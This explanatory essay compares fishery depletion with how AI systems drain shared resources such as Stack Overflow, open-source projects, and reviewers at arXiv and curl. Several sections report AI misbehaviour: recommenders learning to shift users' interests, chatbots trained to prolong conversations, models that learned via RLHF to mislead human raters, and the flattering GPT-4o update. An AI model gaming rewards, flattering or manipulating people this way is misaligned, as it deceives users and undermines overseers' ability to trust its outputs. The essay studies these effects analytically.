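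In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied the incentive for a system to change its users. A system trained only to predict people's next click can improve its score by learning more about them, but its score also improves if their interests become easier to predict. In a simplified simulation of content recommendation, they trained several learners and added a second process that kept the settings of the best performers. With enough of this selection, the learners began to perform better by shifting users' interests, even though each was trained only on its immediate results.

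Short-sighted training, discussed earlier as a way to prevent harmful long-term strategies, may not be enough to prevent them. A company may train every version of its recommender on immediate clicks and still select for influence over users if it runs several versions for months and keeps the one with the best retention. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between groups of users during training, so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it has caused.

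Small changes to recommendations can have large effects on behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. Some effects on engagement lasted for weeks. A company that measured only total use would have counted this as a success, although some users may have been losing sleep.

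Chatbots can also learn to keep people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), researchers at the chatbot company Chai trained a model to score possible replies by how likely they were to prolong the conversation. When the chatbot sent the highest-scoring replies, conversations became longer and more users came back. Either result could mean that users enjoyed the conversations more or that they found it harder to stop.

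Measures other than use can help, but they have weaknesses too. In the Facebook trial, people with ads spent less time on the service but did not value it significantly less, so time and value don't always change together. The price people would ask to give up a service is also an imperfect measure, because someone who feels dependent on it might demand more money than someone who merely enjoys it.

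Saig and Rosenfeld warn that a company could also misuse breaks. Well-timed interruptions can make a reward less predictable and so more compelling, which might strengthen an addictive habit. The same schedule of breaks could make one person visit more often because their interest has recovered and another because they have become more dependent.

### Several services and one person's time

The breaks model assumes that a single service controls how much it draws on the user's interest. But most people use several services that compete for the same free hours, so a service that lets a user rest may send them to a rival.

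Suppose two services draw on the same interest and are equally appealing, with α/β = 0.25 for both. The first suggests a break at half of visits, which holds interest at 0.5. The second then opens and never suggests a break. Its visits grow until interest falls to 0.25. The first service needs interest of 0.5 to keep its visits steady, so it eventually loses all its users. The final result is the same as if neither service had ever suggested a break.

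The second service wins by harvesting more heavily, not by offering anything better. The outcome is even harsher than in the shared fisheries described earlier, where a fisher who held back caught less but could stay in business. But it depends on the two services drawing on a single stock. Someone who is tired of short videos may still want to listen to music, and a service with its own loyal users can hold back with less risk.

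The same conflict can arise inside one company. When Pinterest first penalized images that people quickly abandoned, activity on its home page rose, partly because the change drew people away from other parts of the service. Wang and colleagues noticed because they measured use across all of Pinterest, and the company could then adjust the rule. Two rival companies have no common owner to make such an adjustment, and each sees only its own share of the user's time.

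## When the stock is the human activity that produces data

Companies train language models on the answers, articles and code that people publish on websites. Users can then ask a model instead of visiting those sites. When they do, contributors lose readers, income or a reason to write, so they write less, and the next model has less new text to learn from.

### Copying a text does not use it up

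Unlike catching fish, copying every answer on a website removes nothing from it, but the activity that produces new answers can shrink. This activity can also regrow, somewhat as a fish population does, because questions attract people who can answer them, and good answers attract more people with questions.

The damage therefore depends on how many users the model draws away, and hardly at all on how much text the company copies. A company that trained on only half of a forum's answers would do the same harm if its model drew away as many users. Even a model that learned programming entirely from textbooks could empty a programming forum if it answered questions well enough.

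Public text is also shared among the companies that train on it. A company that sent some of its users back to a forum would alone lose business, while its rivals could train on the new answers too.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best-documented case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The table shows counts from the site's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

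| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The 1,442 questions asked in July 2026 were 0.7% of the March 2014 peak of 207,204. The counts exclude deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

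OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when Stack Overflow had already been shrinking for years. Yearly questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020. One likely reason is the site's unfriendly reputation. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Another possible reason is that programmers with common problems can often find an old answer among the site's roughly 24 million questions. These reasons could explain a slow decline, but they don't easily explain the 92% fall in the three years after 2022.

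del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, with posts on four forums where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose main users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free version was still poor at advanced mathematics. The comparison removes anything that affected all five forums in the same week, such as a holiday.

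Relative to the other forums, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the first six months, and by about 25% toward the end of that period. The researchers call 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison forums too. The method assumes that all five forums would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had beforehand. The result held up when the researchers allowed for different trends, but a change that affected only Stack Overflow in late 2022 could still bias the estimate. The estimated fall in questions alone was 10% and only marginally significant. The study also can't show how much of the later collapse was due to AI, since better models soon affected the comparison forums as well.

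The decline was larger for widely used programming languages, which gave ChatGPT more code to learn from. One would expect this if people were replacing the forum with the chatbot, and strict moderation doesn't obviously explain it.

ChatGPT seems to have replaced valuable posts as well as trivial questions, since the votes that posts received barely changed and experienced users left too. Posts fell by about 22% among users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, 15% among those with more than 100, and only 8% among newcomers. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because a smaller audience makes answering less rewarding. If so, the loss of some users gives others a reason to leave.

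Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and estimated a similar fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. However, they found a sharp drop in posts by new users. The disagreement matters because a community needs newcomers to replace the members it loses.

People who stop posting may still be solving the same problems in private. *Coding Alone?*, a 2026 study of the code-sharing site GitHub, followed the same people over time and found that the link between how much they produced and how much they took part in public reviews and comments weakened. Their contact with new people and other projects declined less. The study measured public activity, so some of the discussion may have moved elsewhere.

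### Fewer visits and closed doors

Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, according to PPC Land, but its total visits rose because of crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. The count of human visits depends on how well crawlers are detected, so better detection can make human traffic appear to fall. People may also be getting their facts from videos or from summaries in search results. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites stronger evidence from a comparison between topics. In that comparison, people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics for which ChatGPT was a good substitute.

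An 8% fall in readers shrinks the group that new editors come from. It need not mean an 8% fall in writing, because most readers never edit an article.

A randomized experiment gives the clearest evidence that AI answers divert visits. Among 1,065 people using the Chrome browser, Google's AI summaries cut clicks from search results to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared, and did not measurably improve how people rated their searches. PPC Land also lists sites that have closed or lost most of their visitors, including Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site that shut down after 21 years. The experiment measured only clicks, so it does not show that fewer clicks lead people to write less.

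Some site owners have responded by restricting access. Reddit, a large discussion site, sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly training on its content, and Reddit executives have considered no longer supplying content to Google. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), an audit, found that restrictions on AI crawlers were spreading quickly, especially among actively maintained sites.

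Restrictions on access can leave a model short of new text even if people write as much as ever. A shortage of training data is therefore weak evidence that the community producing the data has shrunk.

### A chatbot that competes with its forum

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) shows how a useful chatbot can leave its users worse off. In each round of the model, a share p of users asks the chatbot and the rest ask a forum. The chatbot becomes less useful the longer it goes without retraining, because its knowledge goes out of date. The forum becomes less useful as p rises, because fewer people are there to answer. Users choose between the two based on how useful each was in the previous round. The company earns money from each user, pays whenever it retrains the chatbot, and picks the training rounds that bring it the most revenue.

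In one of their examples, the chatbot is worth 3 to a user just after training and loses half its value each round. The forum is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of users who choose the chatbot. Everyone uses the chatbot in the first round, and in each later round they pick whichever was better in the round before.

| Round | Value of the chatbot | Total per user so far | Total with only the forum |
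|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5.63 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 20 |

From the third round on, the chatbot is worth less to users than a busy forum would be. But the forum is empty, so a user who goes back alone gets nothing, and everyone stays with the chatbot. The company never retrains it, because it already has all the users and retraining would cost money without bringing in more revenue. By the sixth round, users have received less in total than if the chatbot had never existed. The name of the paradox comes from road networks, where adding a road can make everyone's journey slower.

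Requiring the company to retrain at least every five rounds would prevent the harm here, because five rounds are worth 5.81 with the chatbot and 5 with the forum.

The outcome is better when some users return to the forum by themselves. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example, the chatbot's share of users is

p = eᶜ/(eᶜ + eᶠ),

where c and f are the values of the chatbot and the forum in the previous round. When c is 3 and f is 0, 95% of users choose the chatbot, and this share falls as the chatbot ages. The company now has a reason to win users back. Its best plan is to retrain in seven of the 20 rounds, counting the first. By these equations, each user then receives about 30 in total, compared with 20 from the forum alone and 12 if the company never retrained after the first round. A working forum therefore also helps people who rarely visit it, because it gives the company a reason to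 keep the chatbot up to date. The figure of 12 probably exaggerates the harm, since under this formula about a third of users keep asking a chatbot that has become worthless.

The model leaves out the chatbot's dependence on new forum posts. Retraining makes the chatbot as good as new even if nobody has posted for years, and the forum recovers as soon as its users return. If retraining needed fresh posts, a company might gain little from retraining when the forum is empty, and a rule on how often to retrain would not help much. However, the model has only one chatbot, and competition between companies could give each a reason to retrain even without a forum.

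More frequent retraining isn't always better either. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that combines what people know. They found that if the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations.

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) presents a related model in which a company chooses what share of questions its chatbot answers. Answering only some can benefit both the company and its users, much as the service in the last section gained visits by suggesting breaks.

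### Shared knowledge with a critical stock

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model includes the slow decay and rebuilding that the forum model lacks. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard on a single case produces some of both, and the general knowledge becomes available to everyone. If an AI adviser supplies the specific knowledge, the doctor has less reason to work hard, so the community learns less even though each doctor's decisions may improve.

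Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision: the more uncertain the community is, the lower X. The next period's stock X′ satisfies

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + v,

where E is the community's total effort, c is how much each unit of effort adds, and v is the uncertainty that arises each period because the world changes. With no effort, a stock of X = 1 and v = 0.1, half the stock is gone after ten periods. Unlike fish, this stock can't regrow unless people work at it.

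People work harder when the stock of general knowledge, X, is high, because general knowledge makes it more useful to understand one's own case. A low stock therefore discourages the effort that would rebuild it. If a 1% drop in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than about 4%, there can be a critical stock below which general knowledge dwindles toward zero and above which it settles at a high level.

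More accurate AI advice raises the critical stock and lowers the high level until the two meet. If accuracy increases further, knowledge collapses from any starting level. The fishery's two equilibria merged in the same way as its fixed catch approached the maximum sustainable yield.

More accurate advice can benefit people in the long run, up to a best level that is below the accuracy that causes collapse. In very large communities that face this trap, the formulas give a best level above 80% of the collapse accuracy. A regulator who aimed for it would have little room for error, like a fishery manager who takes the maximum yield.

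If effort responds less strongly, there is no such trap, although better advice still reduces the stock. An effect of 4% for every 1% is large, and it is an open question whether any real community reacts so strongly. The model also assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, which makes collapse more damaging.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and that generations don't overlap. Older people who pass on what they know could change the results on stability. The objection is reasonable because a few committed teachers might keep a community above its critical stock. Such teachers would help less where experienced members are among those who leave, as they were on Stack Overflow.

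### Software that people use without visiting

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and modify. Its maintainers often earn little from it directly, but users who read the documentation or report problems can bring them a reputation, job offers and paying clients. In vibe coding, an AI agent chooses and combines the software, and the person it works for may never learn whose code it used.

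*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models two opposing effects of AI on open-source software. AI makes new software cheaper to develop, which encourages people to create and share it. It also reduces direct contact with users, which lowers the maintainers' reward. In the paper's main example, 70% of use goes through AI and only direct users bring any reward, so the reward per user falls by 70%. Development costs fall by about 12%, which would offset only about an 11% fall in reward.

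Their formulas imply that the number of shared packages falls by 70% and average quality by about 5%. Users end up about 36% worse off, even after counting the convenience of AI.

These numbers depend on the assumption that a user who works through AI brings the maintainer nothing. Some maintainers have other income, such as grants or contracts with large companies. Koren and colleagues also had no direct estimate of how easily users switch between packages, so they borrowed one from video games.

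Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing web pages, shows part of the pattern. Its downloads have risen, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80%. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so lost visits probably don't explain the whole drop. Customers may also be using AI to make things they would once have bought.

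The two models imply different prospects for recovery. Koren and colleagues' model has no critical stock, so maintainers return if their reward recovers. In the model of knowledge collapse, a community that has fallen below its critical stock keeps losing knowledge even if AI advice stops improving.

### Training on a model's own output

As people publish more text written by AI, companies may end up training new models on the output of old ones. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse," in which each model learns from the output of the one before, rare cases disappear first, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range of text.

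Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a model generates training sets that contain, on average, one example of a rare programming error. About 37% of those sets will contain none. A model trained only on one of these will never mention the error, so models trained on its output can't learn about it either. A larger training set makes this loss less likely, but even rarer errors can still disappear in the same way.

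Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If a company adds artificial data to the original human data instead of replacing it, the error stays limited. To see how replacement increases the error, consider a statistician who estimates an average from a fixed number of real observations, with an expected squared error of one unit. If she generates the same number of artificial observations from that estimate, estimates the average again from those alone, and keeps repeating the process, each new estimate adds another unit, so the expected squared error is 10 units by the tenth estimate.

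If the company keeps everything, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data and adds just 1/100 to the expected squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

This is a good answer to model collapse, but it assumes that the true average never changes. A growing archive preserves what people knew when they wrote it, so it contains nothing about a programming library released last month, and artificial text based on the archive won't add that. A company can therefore avoid model collapse and still have a model that goes out of date.

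### Whether the model still needs its source

Companies may no longer need the old communities to supply new knowledge. In programming and mathematics, software can often check an answer. A company can have its model attempt a problem many times and train it on the solutions that pass. The check adds information that the model's output doesn't contain, so this differs from the closed loop that leads to model collapse. Companies can also pay experts to write answers, and they can learn from their users' conversations.

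Models' progress in programming supports this objection. Koren and colleagues report results on SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix real problems in software on GitHub. The best model in 2024 solved 1.96% of them, and by early 2026 a later version solved 74.2%. Over the same period, new questions on Stack Overflow almost disappeared. Models evidently didn't need a steady supply of new questions to become much better at programming.

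They may still have needed the archive and the code people kept publishing on GitHub. The test also uses existing software, so it provides little evidence about whether models can keep up with new tools.

Automatic checks are less useful when someone has to observe the answer firsthand. No program can work out from old text that a ferry has stopped running or that an update crashes one model of phone. A paid expert could find out, but the company has to know what to ask. On a public forum, the people who run into a problem raise it themselves.

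Conversations with a chatbot can fill part of this gap. A programmer who pastes in an error message from a new library gives the chatbot's company the question, and may later confirm that a fix worked. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this knowledge belongs to the company, while answers on a forum were open to everyone. The decline of public forums could even help a leading company, because its rivals lose training data while it keeps its own, which gives it little reason to protect the forums.

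Other models suggest substitutes change the outcome without removing the conflict. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) considers a firm that decides how much of its data to share with a competing AI company, which then decides how much expert data to buy. Under some conditions, sharing benefits both companies. Acemoglu and colleagues find that artificial data keeps general knowledge above zero even if people stop contributing, but their main conclusions still hold as long as such data is an imperfect substitute for human effort.

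Even the possibility of a substitute weakens the case for conservation. Suppose a company controlled its source of data and saw a 20% chance each year that a substitute would make that source worthless. It would plan like the fishery owner with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, who heavily depleted the stock. The company would have lost little by doing so if the substitute arrived, but if it didn't, the contributors might already have left.

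Contributors lose in either case, because artificial training data doesn't provide income for maintainers or readers for volunteers' articles. People who rely on the public sites lose too. Stack Overflow's old answers are still free to read, but they increasingly describe older tools, and programmers with questions about new tools will more often have to ask a company's model.

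## When the stock is human judgment

AI has made scientific papers, bug reports and chatbot answers much easier to produce, but people still have to check many of them. Volunteers screen papers, programmers investigate reports of security flaws, and users give chatbots' answers ratings that companies can use as training data.

This work needs reviewers who have time and are willing to continue, and overwork can wear them out. Their verdicts also have to stay informative, and they may not if a chatbot learns to flatter the reviewers, as in the first section's example.

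### arXiv's limit on papers

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers without formal peer review. Volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

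Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569. They nearly doubled again by September 2026, to 40,363, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). Other authors can wait days or weeks as a result.

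Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged almost 3% a month. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the total can still grow under a limit on each submitter, because more people can submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expected large collaborations to get around the rule by having different co-authors submit their papers.

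Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit, which counts even rejected papers, ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, although researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The objection is a good argument against treating moderators' capacity as fixed. arXiv could recruit more moderators or automate some of the checks, whereas a fishery manager can't simply add more fish. But authors could use AI to revise a poor paper until it passed the automated checks.

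### Bug reports at curl

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in it. AI made it easy to send in invented ones, and Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes a report about a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. On February 1, 2026, curl ended the payments and left HackerOne, the website that had handled its reports.

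curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports. It again received many reports, but now about 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." Stenberg doesn't credit the improvement to ending payments, though that may have discouraged some invented reports.

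Better reports made more work for curl. One Thursday in May, it received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024 and said he spent almost every working day on the reports. Each can take hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones.

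curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The relief didn't last. In October there was a stretch with about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded," Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The project then asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where more volunteers could help. It also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

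The curl project can't ignore the vulnerability reports it receives. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. He also says that leaving real flaws unfixed would put users at risk. If curl refused to list a real flaw in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, the reporter could appeal and someone else would list it. arXiv has more freedom because it can turn away a correct paper that adds little.

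Many accurate reports still overstate the danger. In November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Stenberg reports that curl confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. Most of the email was useful to curl, but people had to read all of it to find the five vulnerabilities.

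### Why submitters send too much

Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take $128,000 of engineers' time. Each finding would therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check. The company has an interest in making manual review look expensive, but even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost 40 times as much as the scan.

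Suppose a reporter values the credit for a confirmed flaw at $100. If each finding costs 9 cents, it is worth sending when it has more than about a one in 1,100 chance of being real. If everyone sent findings that weak, reviewers would spend about $40,000 to confirm each flaw. The reporter has the same incentive as a boat owner in an open-access fishery, who counts only the boat's own costs and catch. The days of skilled work a report once took discouraged weak ones, much as high costs can protect an unmanaged fishery.

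The delays also affect other people. Suppose arXiv's moderators can check 40,000 papers a month and already have a backlog. One extra paper makes each paper behind it wait about a minute longer. The extra paper's author loses nothing, but the delays to 12,000 later papers add up to nine days.

A researcher who held back minor reports would do little good if others kept sending them. Several people often run the same AI tools on curl, so someone who doesn't report a minor flaw may soon see another person get the credit. The curl project no longer pays for reports, which lowers the incentive to send them, but it can't remove the incentive completely because it still needs people to report serious flaws.

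### When the score rises and quality falls

People can't judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Beyond a certain point, the score may keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization.

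The optimizer's curse, described earlier for fish stocks, explains why the highest-scoring answer is usually not as good as its score, but not why quality would fall when there are more answers to choose from. If the reward model's errors are random and about the same size for every answer, choosing from more answers still tends to produce a better one. Quality can fall if a rare kind of answer gets a very high score it doesn't deserve, because a wider search is more likely to find one.

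For example, suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds random error with the same distribution. One answer in 1,000 is a confident bluff of average quality that always scores 10. The company generates a number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers compared | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
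|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is a bluff, and with 1,000 the chance is 63%. A company that tracked only the score would see steady improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. When they did this by picking the best of many answers, the gain in true quality followed the formula

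d(α − βd),

where d measures how far optimization has moved the answers from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. This has the same shape as the logistic growth curve. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared by d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally allowed more improvement.

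The resemblance to logistic growth is only mathematical. In a fishery, the horizontal axis is the size of the stock, while here it is the amount of optimization. A company that has gone past the peak can return to it by optimizing less, without waiting for anything to regrow.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality often started to fall before training had gone through the data once. Their judge was also a language model, so neither study shows how well people would have noticed the decline.

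Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and the researchers compared answers from before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After training, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. The model had become more convincing without becoming more accurate, so participants' approval was weaker evidence of a correct answer, even though they had as much time as before. Overworked reviewers have less time for each answer, so they would probably be even easier to mislead.

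### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

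A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contained useful information. But users may give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. That matters more when a company trains a model to get more thumbs-ups than when it only uses the ratings to spot problems.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the version. A few experts had noticed a problem that the approval of many more users hid.

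The episode is weaker evidence about the ratings. OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't report their effects separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

### Which losses can be reversed

OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o because it had kept a copy, and users' ability to recognize a good answer didn't have to recover first. Northern cod, by contrast, took decades to recover after the fishery closed.

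New ratings can also repair a reward model quickly. In the example with the bluffs, the company could show people the highest-scoring answers, and anyone who checked the facts would mark the bluffs down. A reward model trained on those ratings would stop favoring them. But new raters don't help if they make the same mistakes as the old ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A company with that problem needs raters with more expertise or time, or a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

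Reviewers' hours aren't a renewable stock either. A moderator can't save an unused hour from Monday for Tuesday, and a long queue today doesn't reduce the hours available next month. A backlog clears once fewer items arrive for review.

Reviewers' willingness to continue is closer to a fish stock, because overwork can reduce it and rest may restore it. But the number of submissions doesn't fall when reviewers leave, so the workload acts like a fixed catch. If ten reviewers share 100 reports a week and two leave, the load on each of the others rises from 10 reports to 12.5, which gives them more reason to leave too. The loss could then spread as it did on Stack Overflow, where the departure of some contributors may have given others less reason to stay.

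There is little evidence that this has happened to reviewers. The accounts from arXiv and curl describe heavier workloads and strain, but not fewer reviewers. Stenberg worried about the health of the curl team but expected it to survive. The number of reports may also fall by itself, because nobody can report a flaw again once it is fixed. Stenberg expects reports to slow eventually, although better AI tools could first increase them.

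Lost trust may take longer to repair than a faulty score. A programmer who has read dozens of invented reports may dismiss a real one, and a user who has caught a chatbot flattering them may discount its praise even after the company fixes the chatbot. At curl, trust seems to have recovered within months, since Stenberg now objects when people call AI-assisted reports "slop." But Stenberg works on curl full time and kept reading the reports. A volunteer who gave up when invented reports were pouring in might never have seen the reports improve.

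## What has kept harvests sustainable

The limits that arXiv and curl set in 2026 are too new to judge. Fisheries managers have tried catch limits, fishing rights and local rules for decades, and their experience is the best evidence of which remedies work against which causes of depletion. Researchers have also tested several remedies on artificial agents, and companies have tried a few on real users.

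### Catch limits that fall with the stock

A harvest control rule, fixed in advance, sets the permitted harvest from the estimated stock. It mainly protects against misjudgment. Suppose the managers of the logistic stock from earlier sections, with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, adopt the following rule. Nobody fishes at 200 tonnes or less. Between 200 and 500 tonnes, the fleet may take a share of the stock equal to

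20% × (S − 200)/300,

which rises from zero to 20%. Above 500 tonnes the share stays at 20%. The table compares this rule with a fixed quota and a fixed share, all in tonnes per year.

| Stock | Growth | Fixed quota | Fixed share of 20% | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 96 | 100 | 80 | 53 |
| 300 | 84 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 | 64 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

The three policies allow the same catch when the stock is 500 tonnes. If a bad year cuts the stock to 300 tonnes, it shrinks by 16 tonnes a year under the fixed quota but grows by 24 under the fixed share and by 64 under the control rule.

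The control rule is also safer when the stock estimate is wrong. If managers believe there are 500 tonnes of fish when there are only 400, a fixed quota of 100 tonnes empties the fishery in the twenty-second year. If they always count twice as many fish as there are, the stock dwindles toward zero under the fixed share. Under the control rule, the same error leaves about 217 tonnes of fish and a catch of 68 tonnes a year. The stock is badly depleted but doesn't collapse, because the permitted share falls as the estimate falls.

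This protection fails if the estimate doesn't fall when the stock does. A manager who relies on a catch rate that stays level as the stock falls will never reach the part of the rule that cuts the share. Old data are also dangerous. In the earlier example of a cold winter and an eight-year-old count, the fixed share emptied the fishery in the ninth year, and the control rule only postpones this to the thirteenth.

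A rule can also make it harder for a government to delay a quota cut, as the Canadian government did for cod in 1989. But a government willing to ignore a target may ignore a rule too, so the benefit depends on whether the law requires the minister to follow it.

### Have managed stocks recovered?

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) reports that the fish stocks scientists assess are, on average, growing and have reached their targets. Those stocks supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. Regions with less developed management had, on average, three times the harvest rate and half as many fish as the assessed stocks.

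The timing supports the view that management helped. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) reports that fishing pressure rose and stocks fell until the mid-1990s, when both trends reversed. The United States began requiring catch limits and rebuilding plans in 1996, and Japan introduced catch limits based on stock assessments in 1997. Of the stocks an earlier study classed as overfished in 2009, 78% had improved.

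The comparison between regions is weaker evidence. Countries that can afford to assess their fish stocks can also afford patrols, and their fishers may find it easier to earn a living some other way. Some of the difference may therefore come from wealth rather than from any particular fishing rule.

An average can also hide many stocks in poor condition. If one stock is at 240% of its target and two are at 60%, the average is 120%, even though two of the three are depleted. *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) calculated the global trend in ten ways, for example by weighting stocks equally or by size. Six showed a recovery and four did not. Up to 48% of the stocks were still below their target size in 2016, down from a peak of 57% in 2007. Overfishing had declined more clearly, with fleets taking too large a share from up to 40% of the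 stocks, down from 59% in 1989.

Fisheries worldwide look worse than the assessed half. The UN's FAO classed 62.4% of stocks as sustainable in its 2026 report, down from 64.5% two years earlier. MSC (2026), a body that certifies sustainable fisheries, notes that the new report used a different method and covered more stocks, so part of the drop may not be real. Larger stocks tend to do better. By weight, 72.6% of the assessed catch came from sustainably fished stocks (Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026)).

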